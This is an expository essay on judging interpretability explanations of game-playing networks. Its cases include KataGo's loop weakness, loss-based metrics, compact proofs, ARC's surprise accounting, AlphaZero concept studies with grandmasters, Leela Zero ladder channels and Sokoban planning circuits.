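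A good explanation of the Go network's strategy might have revealed its weakness with loops of stones. Stones in Go survive as long as their group touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. Suppose a network estimated a group's liberties by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours. In a loop, the same count could travel all the way round and get added twice, so the network would overestimate the group's safety. Somebody who knew the procedure could have predicted this error before seeing any games.

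KataGo's developers later added positions of this kind to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new looping attack still won 65% of games against a December 2023 version that used 4,096 visits per move. The main developer then added positions from that attack, but another version of the attack won 56% of games against a May 2024 network, even with 65,536 visits. A person can easily handle the shapes involved correctly. Both win rates were lower than the original attack's, so the extra training seems to have made the weakness harder to exploit without removing it.

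The case also illustrates why high coverage (the share of positions an explanation accounts for) can be misleading. If dangerous loops appeared in one of every 10,000 positions in ordinary games, the explanation "KataGo correctly judges which groups are safe" could be right in 99.99% of test positions and still miss the weakness. An opponent who knew about the weakness could produce a loop in every game.

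### Stating how precise an explanation is

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob argues that a network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision. At the finest scale, an explanation would have to account for every bit of noise that training left in the weights. At the coarsest, a very crude explanation can look nearly complete. For example, an n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words usually follow the previous few. Vaintrob estimates that such a model accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large modern language model, but this does not show that the language model works by counting short phrases.

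This is possible because of how researchers calculate the share of loss explained:

share explained = (L₀ − L_E) / (L₀ − L_N)

An explanation can be scored by (L₀ − L_E)/(L₀ − L_N), where L₀ is the loss of a crude baseline, L_N is the network's loss, and L_E is the loss when the explanation replaces the network. Suppose we measure how well chess networks predict a strong player's moves, using invented numbers. Guessing at random among 32 legal moves gives a loss of 5 bits per position. A strong network has a loss of 2.0 bits, a weak one 2.2, and our explanation of the strong network 2.3. The explanation therefore achieves 2.7/3.0, or 90%, of the strong network's improvement over guessing. But the weak network would score 93% as an explanation of the strong one, so our explanation may capture nothing that makes the strong network better than the weak one.

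Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debate this problem for language models in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Buck Shlegeris points out that even GPT-2 small gets most of the way to GPT-4 on this measure. Ryan Greenblatt roughly calculates that an explanation of a large model needs to account for about 99% of the loss, since dropping below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Existing explanations fell far short of this. One of the best explained a part of GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words. The explanation recovered 77% of that part's effect on the loss, and a more specific version recovered only 30–40%.

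Neel Nanda replies that explaining an important part of a model, or the gist of it, may be useful enough. He also suspects that some of the missing performance comes from clumsy experiments, because replacing part of a network with an explanation can disturb the rest. He argues that the important differences between two models may lie in a few crucial places where the stronger one gets the answer right. That is a reason to test explanations in those places. In chess, we could choose positions where the strong network finds a winning move and the weak one doesn't, then check which network's move our explanation matches.

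Nanda also suggests measuring what share of the gap between the weak model and the strong one an explanation covers. Shlegeris correctly objects that this only rescales the numbers, but the new scale is harder to misread. In the chess example, the explanation's score would go from 90% to −50%, because it is worse than the weak network by half the gap between the two networks.

Vaintrob proposes measuring an explanation's precision against weaker versions of the same network, such as copies saved during training. If our explanation has a loss of 2.3 bits, we find the copy that also has a loss of 2.3 bits and repeat our experiments on it. If the look-ahead we found in the finished network is missing from the earlier copy, a network can reach that loss without look-ahead.

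A high share of explained loss also doesn't show that an explanation describes the right network. Another chess network of equal strength would score 100%, even if it often chose different moves for different reasons. A better test measures how well the explanation predicts the network's own moves and combines this with the interventions described earlier.

An explanation can predict most of a network's individual moves and still rarely predict every move in a game. If it predicts 90% of moves and its errors are independent, it has about a 1.5% chance of predicting every move in a game where the network makes 40. At 99%, the chance is about 67%.

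### When extra detail is worth its length

We can compare length and accuracy directly if we measure both in bits. An event to which an explanation gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record for somebody who already has the explanation. Suppose that one account of a chess network typically gives its actual move a probability of 1/8, which leaves 3 bits per position. A fuller account gives it 1/2, which leaves 1 bit, but takes 10,000 more bits to state. The totals below leave out the length that both accounts share:

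| Positions | Shorter account | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 bits | 11,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 15,000 bits | 15,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 300,000 bits | 110,000 bits |

The fuller account saves 2 bits per position, so it makes up for its extra length only beyond 5,000 positions. Below that number, recording the exceptions to the shorter account takes fewer bits than stating the additional detail.

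The answer can change with the number of positions we count, and the calculation doesn't tell us how many to use. A network with 100 million 16-bit weights takes 1.6 billion bits to write down, and the weights predict every move with certainty. Beyond about 1.6 billion positions, the raw weights therefore beat even the fuller account. Since a chess network can produce as many moves as we ask for, the number of positions reflects how much precision we want.

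The calculation also gives every position equal weight. If a special rule for looped groups in Go takes 200 bits to state and saves 2 bits each time a loop appears, it breaks even after 100 loops. At one loop per 10,000 positions, that takes a million positions of ordinary play. Anyone worried about a hostile opponent would want the rule included much sooner.

### Proofs that use an explanation to save work

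In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network performs well. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

Each network has one attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number just below it. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually gets the highest score.

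Each proof has two parts. A program uses the network's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy, and a mathematical argument shows that the true accuracy can't be lower. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations that the program performs. They compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
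| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of attention | about 2 million | 31.6% |

The first proof checks all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and requires no understanding of the network. The second uses the fact that the attention head averages the contributions of the numbers it reads. To cover the input (10, 50, 20, 30), the second proof only needs to check simpler inputs that keep the maximum, 50, and the last number, 30, fill the other places with numbers from the original, and contain at most three different numbers. If the network is right about all of these, it must also be right about the original input.

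The third proof treats many small numbers together instead of checking each one. The network gives little attention to numbers well below the maximum, so the proof can assume the worst about them. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the network to the most harmful values possible.

Shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the mechanism but generally gave weaker guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fit this assumption more closely. The compact-proofs method therefore penalises false or imprecise explanations, even short ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising because it takes many explanatory virtues into account. It also produced the guaranteed accuracies that helped to resolve the dispute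 about permutation networks.

The main difficulty is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects that each raise or lower a score by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they typically change the score by about 0.1 in total, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which would change it by 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention head separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

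This problem is likely to be much worse in a chess network with 15 layers. Even for their one-layer networks, Gross and colleagues could not find a shortcut for the part that copies numbers, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The number of operations is also only a rough guide to whether a person can understand a proof, since a computer may be able to check a very long list of special cases quickly.

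### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, including those nobody has reason to expect. Proving that something has no hidden pattern is often very hard. For example, mathematicians expect one tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

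ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further pattern until somebody points one out. They give a best estimate instead of a guarantee, and new discoveries can overturn them. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

To compare such explanations, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, both in bits:

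total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences or free choices in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. The table shows how the total changes as we notice more of its structure:

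| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be false as true, so each of the 256 results carries 1 bit of information. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, which reduces this to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per result. The last two patterns together show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. For any input, one of the two halves is therefore true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true".

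The third row improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the explanation is incomplete without it. A search that kept only discoveries with an immediate benefit might easily have discarded it. This is a practical problem for anyone who, like ARC, hopes to find explanations automatically by reducing total surprise step by step.

Surprise accounting allows an explanation to be any length, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list is a good enough explanation if it meets this condition. Similarly, an account of the pattern network that names 300 separate patterns is adequate if nothing shorter makes its moves equally unsurprising. Even if Lillicrap and Kording are right that a Go network has no compact description, a very long explanation of it could still be the best one possible.

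ARC also suggests deciding when to stop looking by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If they match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. This works for the circuit because ARC built it and knows that it contains no other planned structure. For a trained network, we would have to estimate how much selection training applied to one behaviour, which is much harder.

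The scores also depend on judgements about what is a coincidence. Noticing the final OR gate uses 1 bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. A network with millions of weights allows many defensible ways to count the free choices in an explanation, and ARC has not settled on a general method. Heuristic explanations are also weak when an opponent is looking for exceptions, because they rely on default assumptions. Unless someone has pointed out that loops are special, the default is that KataGo judges looped groups as well as any others.

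ARC has since proposed another standard. *Low probability estimation* describes its conjecture that whenever we can estimate a quantity by running a network on random inputs, a method that uses the network's structure should do at least as well. By this standard, an explanation would be complete enough if it could replace sampling for the quantity we care about. It would be most valuable for events that sampling tends to miss. Someone who watches 1,000 ordinary games may never see KataGo misjudge a loop, so even a long explanation would be worth having if it let us reliably estimate how often that happens.

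## Explanations that people can learn and use

The best available explanation may be true but too long for anyone to follow. An explanation is intelligible to a person if that person can understand it and use it to draw conclusions about the network. An intelligible explanation can still be false, as is the rule that the pattern network gives up material when checkmate follows.

Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, gives an example of a faithful explanation that people can't understand. A change too small to see can make an image-recognition network label an image differently. The altered image correctly shows what would have changed the output, but a person who compares it with the original sees no difference and learns nothing.

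### Predicting, playing better and answering questions

We can test whether somebody understands an explanation by asking them to predict the network's moves. Under one definition that Schut quotes, a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently" predict its results. Zachary Lipton's stricter notion, simulatability, requires that a person be able to step through the model's decision process in their head. Nobody can do this with the raw arithmetic. Schut estimates that, at one operation per second, a person would need hundreds of years to complete a single pass through a language model with 7 billion weights. A simulatable account of a chess network would have to replace the arithmetic with a far shorter procedure.

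When a chess network is strong, a grandmaster may predict many of its moves just by finding good moves, without knowing anything about the network. Prediction tests should therefore include positions where the network makes mistakes.

Another test is whether people play better after studying the explanation. The result mostly depends on whether the lesson is true of chess. The chess teacher's explanation of the knight sacrifice on g6 helps a student just as much whether the network looked ahead or recognised a pattern. Somebody who knows that KataGo misjudges looped groups can predict some of its blunders but won't play Go any better against people.

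We can also ask whether a person can get correct answers about the network when they need them, such as whether it would still give up the knight if there were a pawn on f4. They might work out the answer from an explanation they remember, or consult a system that provides it.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations

Chess players would most easily learn an explanation that used concepts they already knew. McGrath and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games, contains information that matches such concepts.

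They took positions from 100,000 human games and used simple programs to score each position for each concept. Some of these programs came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which has separate scores for things like mobility, threats and king safety. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks, pins and contested files. They then trained probes to predict each score from the 16,384 activations at the end of each of the network's 20 main layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved throughout training. For a concept with a continuous score c, a probe with weights w and constant b minimised

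average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

where z is the vector of activations. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. This keeps the probe simple, so that it has to find the concept in the activations instead of computing it. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the network's raw input, and others to predict random numbers.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input. For Stockfish's overall score, r² exceeded 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 of the million training steps. (An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) Predictions of whether the opponent threatened mate in one improved from layer to layer. Predictions of threats in general were best in an early layer and much worse in later ones, perhaps because the network had finished using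 that information or had stored it in a form that a weighted sum couldn't read. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict from any layer. A second training run gave very similar results.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of these positions, the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it is more useful for its network to take the capture into account. The network therefore seems to contain something close, but not identical, to Stockfish's score, and somebody who described it as "Stockfish's score" would make predictable mistakes.

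McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes, like others, can't show that the network uses a concept. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and changing the board to separate the two is hard. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, we can't move the queen out of danger without exposing the king to check. The penalty on the probe's weights can hide a concept that the network represents separately on many squares. The scores are partly arbitrary, since another engine or a grandmaster would judge king safety differently, and no value of r² settles whether a concept is present.

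Probes can only find concepts that somebody has thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also applied non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that Jonas and Kording used on their microprocessor, to the activations of each layer. Some of the factors were related to the choice of move, and they showed the network computing the possible moves over several layers. We'd expect this from AlphaZero's design, because each step passes information only between neighbouring squares, so a bishop's long diagonal takes several layers to cover. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary. Factorisation finds patterns without using human concepts, but a person still has to work out what each pattern means.

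### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has learned chess concepts that people don't know, existing chess vocabulary may not be enough to describe them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such concepts and teach them without putting them into words.

They first chose difficult positions, in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in training preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected. They then looked for a vector with as few non-zero entries as possible whose product with the network's activations was higher along the selected line than along the rejected ones. For a plan that works by preventing something, they looked for a product that was lower along the selected line. Each vector was a candidate concept, but many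 represented ideas that people already knew or that applied to only one position.

To find concepts that applied more widely, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each one to a student network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Students learned a concept faster from its own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But students trained on concept positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so the concept positions seem to have been useful for learning chess in general.

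The researchers then tested novelty. They collected the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions used, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. However, both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network, so the test measures which activity human games tend to produce in that network. It doesn't measure what people know, since a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games.

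Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, took part in the final test:

1. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The correct answer was the move that AlphaZero chose.
2. The player studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's move and some of the continuations from its search.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

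The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages imply that the players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

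In a puzzle for one concept the grandmasters had to learn, one player suggested developing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, which in one continuation makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the player called the move to g5 "clever". The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

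It is hard to say exactly what the player learned. Schut concedes that it may not be clear what the examples of this concept have in common. The researchers linked this concept to the human concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they found links between 29% of all possible pairs of concepts, so a link alone doesn't explain much. The player may have acquired a skill that neither the player nor the researchers could describe.

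The improvement could also have come from the players becoming better at looking for the kind of move an engine would play. The study had no control group, and Schut acknowledges that it didn't measure whether the players also improved on concepts they hadn't studied. She doubts that such general learning had a large effect, because top players already work extensively with engines, and adds that it would still be useful. However, it wouldn't show that anyone had learned a particular concept.

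The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut gives a standard error of 0.12. That seems too low, since the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this pattern of gains and losses. The improvement would probably still be more than chance, but by a much smaller margin. Schut describes the study as a proof of concept.

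The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret, because a player who matches AlphaZero's move may have become better at chess or better at predicting AlphaZero, and these are almost impossible to tell apart in these puzzles. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but chose another, which suggests they could partly predict it without being convinced by it.

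The experiment also doesn't establish that the concepts describe how the network chooses moves. Schut and colleagues showed that pushing the activations along a concept's vector could help the network solve puzzles on that theme, but they used themes that people had already labelled. The grandmasters learned from continuations that AlphaZero's search produced, so what they learned may reflect the engine more than the policy network. The study is good evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero's analysis, but weaker evidence that they came to understand its network.

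### How Leela Zero reads ladders

In Go, researchers have compared a human concept with a network's internals more directly. A ladder is a sequence in which the attacker keeps threatening to capture some stones and the defender keeps extending them to escape. The chase runs diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures them. If the defender already has a stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, the defender can connect to it and escape.

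In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research studied how the network of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, detects ladder breakers. They created 50 pairs of positions that were identical except that one had a breaker. The policy network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one.

The researchers then used activation patching to find where the difference came from. The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel has one activation for every point on the board. They ran the network on a position without a breaker, but in the first five layers they replaced channel 118's activations with those from the matching position with a breaker. This produced about 80% of the breaker's effect, measured on the logarithm of the probability, which is enough to reduce a probability of 40% to roughly 6%. The next most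 influential channel produced about 16% of the effect.

"Channel 118 detects ladder breakers" is therefore a good short explanation, and causal evidence supports it. But the channel doesn't match the human concept exactly. Moving one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder completely changed the network's move probabilities but hardly changed the channel's activations. The channel may track something simpler, such as whether the defender has stones in a certain direction, and other parts of the network may recognise the ladder. The channel also deals with ladders in only one of the four diagonal directions. The network seems to have a similar channel for each of the others, whereas a person needs only one concept for all four.

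The researchers made less progress in explaining how the channel gets its information. They identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help produce it, but these accounted for only about 40% of its effect. A Go player can use the short explanation to predict many of the network's moves, but that explanation doesn't cover most of the mechanism.

An expert Go player who commented on this work thought the mismatch would be greater for liberties, the empty points that a group touches. Strong players care less about the literal number than about what the commenter called "fighting liberties", which is roughly how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. If a group has two liberties, but the opponent needs a preparatory move before playing safely on one of them, capturing the group takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can also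 depend on which of the opponent's groups the group is fighting, and it isn't always a whole number.

The commenter expected the network to track something like this, probably through rules of thumb. Leela Zero had sometimes failed to notice that a large group was down to its last liberty, which suggests that it hadn't learned to count liberties exactly. The commenter's guess was informed, but nobody had tested it by intervening on the network. If it is right, a researcher who trained a probe to find literal liberties might get fairly high accuracy and wrongly conclude that the network counts them. The probe would fail most often in complicated fights, where the two counts differ and a correct explanation would be most useful.

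### Whether adequacy depends on the learner

"It tracks fighting liberties" is a helpful explanation for an expert but almost meaningless to a beginner, which supports the view that explanations are adequate only relative to a learner. Schut similarly treats explanations as tools whose form should depend on their audience and purpose, and doesn't look for a single definition of interpretability. When the purpose is safety, an explanation should describe the network's internal mechanisms faithfully. When it is to discover something new about the world, she thinks an explanation may depart somewhat from those mechanisms if it captures the real causes in the field being studied.

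On the opposing view, whether an explanation is adequate depends on facts about the network, not on whether people find it satisfying. A beginner may be satisfied with "it counts liberties" even if that is false.

As with van Fraassen's why-questions, the learner's needs determine what to explain and how much detail to leave out, but not whether the explanation is true. Schut's example of discovery doesn't really contradict this, because a chess student who learns a sound principle from a network that uses some other method has a good explanation of chess, but not of the network.

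A beginner might learn more from an approximation such as "it counts liberties" than from a precise account that they can't follow. Teaching the approximation seems reasonable if the beginner also knows roughly where it fails, for instance in complicated fights. We can measure how often it fails by comparing its predictions with the network's moves and with the results of interventions. These measurements don't depend on the learner, whose purpose determines only how much error is tolerable.

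Learners can also come to understand explanations they couldn't follow before. A beginner can study Go until fighting liberties make sense, and the grandmasters' results suggest that even the best players can pick up unfamiliar ideas from a few examples. So if nobody currently understands an explanation, that isn't a good reason to reject it permanently.

### A system that answers questions

Some explanations may be too long for anyone to hold in mind, no matter how much they study. In those cases, the question-answering system suggested in the discussion of Filan's challenge might be enough, if its answers were reliable.

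Chess players already use engines in a similar way. One said that when they don't understand the solution to a puzzle, they enter the move they would have played, see how the engine replies, and keep trying alternatives until they discover, say, that a bishop blocks their plan. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of exchange to their lessons, so that players could find out why AlphaZero rejected their moves.

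The engine in these exchanges shows that one move is better than another, but the person has to work out the general lesson, which can take many questions. This can be even harder in Go, where another player pointed out that it may take a hundred moves to see why a move was good.

These questions are also about the game, not the network. Running a policy network shows exactly what it would do in a given position, but doesn't explain why. A system that explained the network would also have to answer questions about causes, such as which activations raised the knight move's score and what would happen if we replaced them. We could check a sample of its answers by carrying out the interventions. Without such checks, it might give plausible but wrong answers, and even a large sample might miss errors about rare positions.

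The person also has to know what to ask. Before anyone discovered KataGo's weakness, a reliable system could have confirmed that the program misjudges looped groups, but only if somebody had thought to ask about loops. The system would be much more useful if it also pointed out where the network was likely to behave differently than the person expected.

Reliable answers may well be enough for somebody making a specific decision, such as whether to trust a network's move in a particular position. But they don't necessarily help that person understand the strategy, any more than looking up moves in an endgame table does.

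## A Sokoban network whose planning was traced to its weights

Researchers have explained one game-playing network in unusual detail, down to the weights that carry out individual steps. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The network's training levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge.

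### A network without a built-in planner

Programs that solve such puzzles often combine a model of the game with a procedure for searching through possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their network neither. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that the network's moves earn more reward.

The best all-round version has three layers. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. To update its channels, a layer applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Most kernels cover 3 × 3 squares, so a square's new value depends mainly on its old value and those of its immediate neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations for the next move.

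After training, this network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. On harder levels, its success rate rose by about 5% when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was making good use of extra time. But a large collection of rules of thumb might also behave this way, so later researchers looked inside the network.

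### Plans that a probe can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of this design and fitted linear probes to its activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another predicted which direction the player would next step onto it from. The probes used only the 32 activations that one layer held for the square, and they did far better than probes given the board itself.

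The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. Routes changed before the player had acted on them. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box, but the arrows soon switched to a longer route. In other levels, two routes led to the same target until one of them changed. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the predictions grew more accurate over the 15 extra runs through the layers.

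To test whether the moves depended on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28–34% when they added random vectors of similar size. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 56–81% with the probe's vectors and 4–32% with random ones.

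Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels with a network they had trained themselves. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the push as intended in 49% of cases, or 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any of them. Edits to the player's planned steps worked less often, in 7% and 21% of cases by the same two measures.

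They also found that the player sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduced the network's reward. Making the network wait six steps before it moved removed about 75% of these early circles. The walking apparently gives the network time to improve its plan.

### Channels that store future pushes

These experiments show that the network represents future pushes and that its moves depend on them, but not how it computes those pushes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the network from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found they could read the plan without a probe. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high value on a square means the network will push a box right when the box is on that square.

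They identified 59 channels that they call path channels: 20 for pushing boxes, 10 for moving the player and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mostly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no label.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has passed, and then the push moves to a short-term channel.

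The network also has to turn a route for a box into steps for the player. Kernels copy the box's route into the player's channels and shift it by one square, because the player has to stand behind the box to push it. Four channels then pick out the value at the player's current square, and another four spread it across the board for the final layers to use.

### How a path grows, fails and changes

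Kernels that respond to the board start a path by activating path channels near boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels lengthen the path. If the network plans to push a box right from a square, the box will land one square to the right, so a forward kernel activates the "right" channel there too. A backward kernel activates the same channel one square to the left, because a push from there would bring the box to the square already on the path.

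Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and the target is on the fifth. The "right" channel might start with activity on the first and fourth squares. One round of extension adds the second and third squares, which completes the route.

Turn kernels extend a path from one direction's channel into another's, for instance from "right" on one square to "down" on the next. They have smaller weights than the kernels that continue straight, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it. Negative contributions keep paths from running past a target or into a wall. Channels for different directions also inhibit one another on the same square, leaving only the strongest active. This inhibition involves only the short-term channels, so it doesn't erase plans for later moves.

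A small made-up level shows how these parts work together. The box is on A, the target is on T, # is a wall, and the other squares are empty:

```
#  .  .  .  #
.  A  B  C  #
#  #  D  #  #
#  #  T  #  #
```

The solution is to push the box right once and then down twice. A second push to the right would leave the box stuck on C. Suppose continuing straight has a value of 1 and turning has 0.5. When a path runs into a wall, the wall square gets a value of −2. A square next to a negative value on its path adds that value to its own one step later. To keep the example short, we ignore the path that would grow backwards from T.

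| Step | "Right" at B | "Right" at C | "Right" at the wall | Planned push from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | right |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | right |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | down |

At first, "right" is stronger than "down" at B (1 against 0.5), so the path continues to C and into the wall. The negative value then travels back along the path, lowering C to 1 − 2 = −1 and B to 1 − 1 = 0. "Down" is now stronger at B, so the plan changes before the box has moved, and the path grows through D to the target.

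The kernels that lengthen a path also carry negative values along it, and the alternative emerges because nothing suppresses it any longer. The network therefore doesn't need a separate part to detect the failure and trigger a new plan. The real network uses many overlapping channels and much less tidy numbers.

Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a 20 × 20 level, where the path grew backwards from the target. It went straight past a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction, and a path in the other direction led to the solution.

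### Testing the parts

To check whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their contents from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes the memory but keeps whatever the network can compute immediately, so it is less disruptive than setting the channels to zero throughout. The share of medium-difficulty levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Since these last two tests erased the same number of channels, that number alone can't explain the difference.

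They also edited the channels to produce a different move, again counting a success if the edit worked for any alternative move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the player's channels worked in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, which may be why even direct edits to them often failed.

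To test pruning, the researchers took cases from 512 levels in which part of a path had lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square became negative. They made the negative value positive and checked whether the path survived. It did in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They suggest that short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions and to avoid getting boxes stuck. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test without those cases. In the 20 × 20 level, the same edit produced a planned route through a wall.

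Some of the evidence that directions compete comes from a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a prediction that we probably wouldn't make from the network's ordinary play. If the network takes whichever path connects first, it shouldn't need to compare lengths. They started it with two partial paths already in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network usually takes short routes because they take less time to build.

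The explanation also helped the researchers repair a failure. On boards much larger than those used in training, the activation fades as a path gets longer. The network's final layers work only on 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, but multiplying the weights that update and maintain the channels by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 × 25. A factor of 1.4 could make the activations chaotic.

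### How good the explanation is

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partially reverse-engineered the network. It sometimes switches from one box to another partway through a route to save steps, and they can't explain when it does this. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

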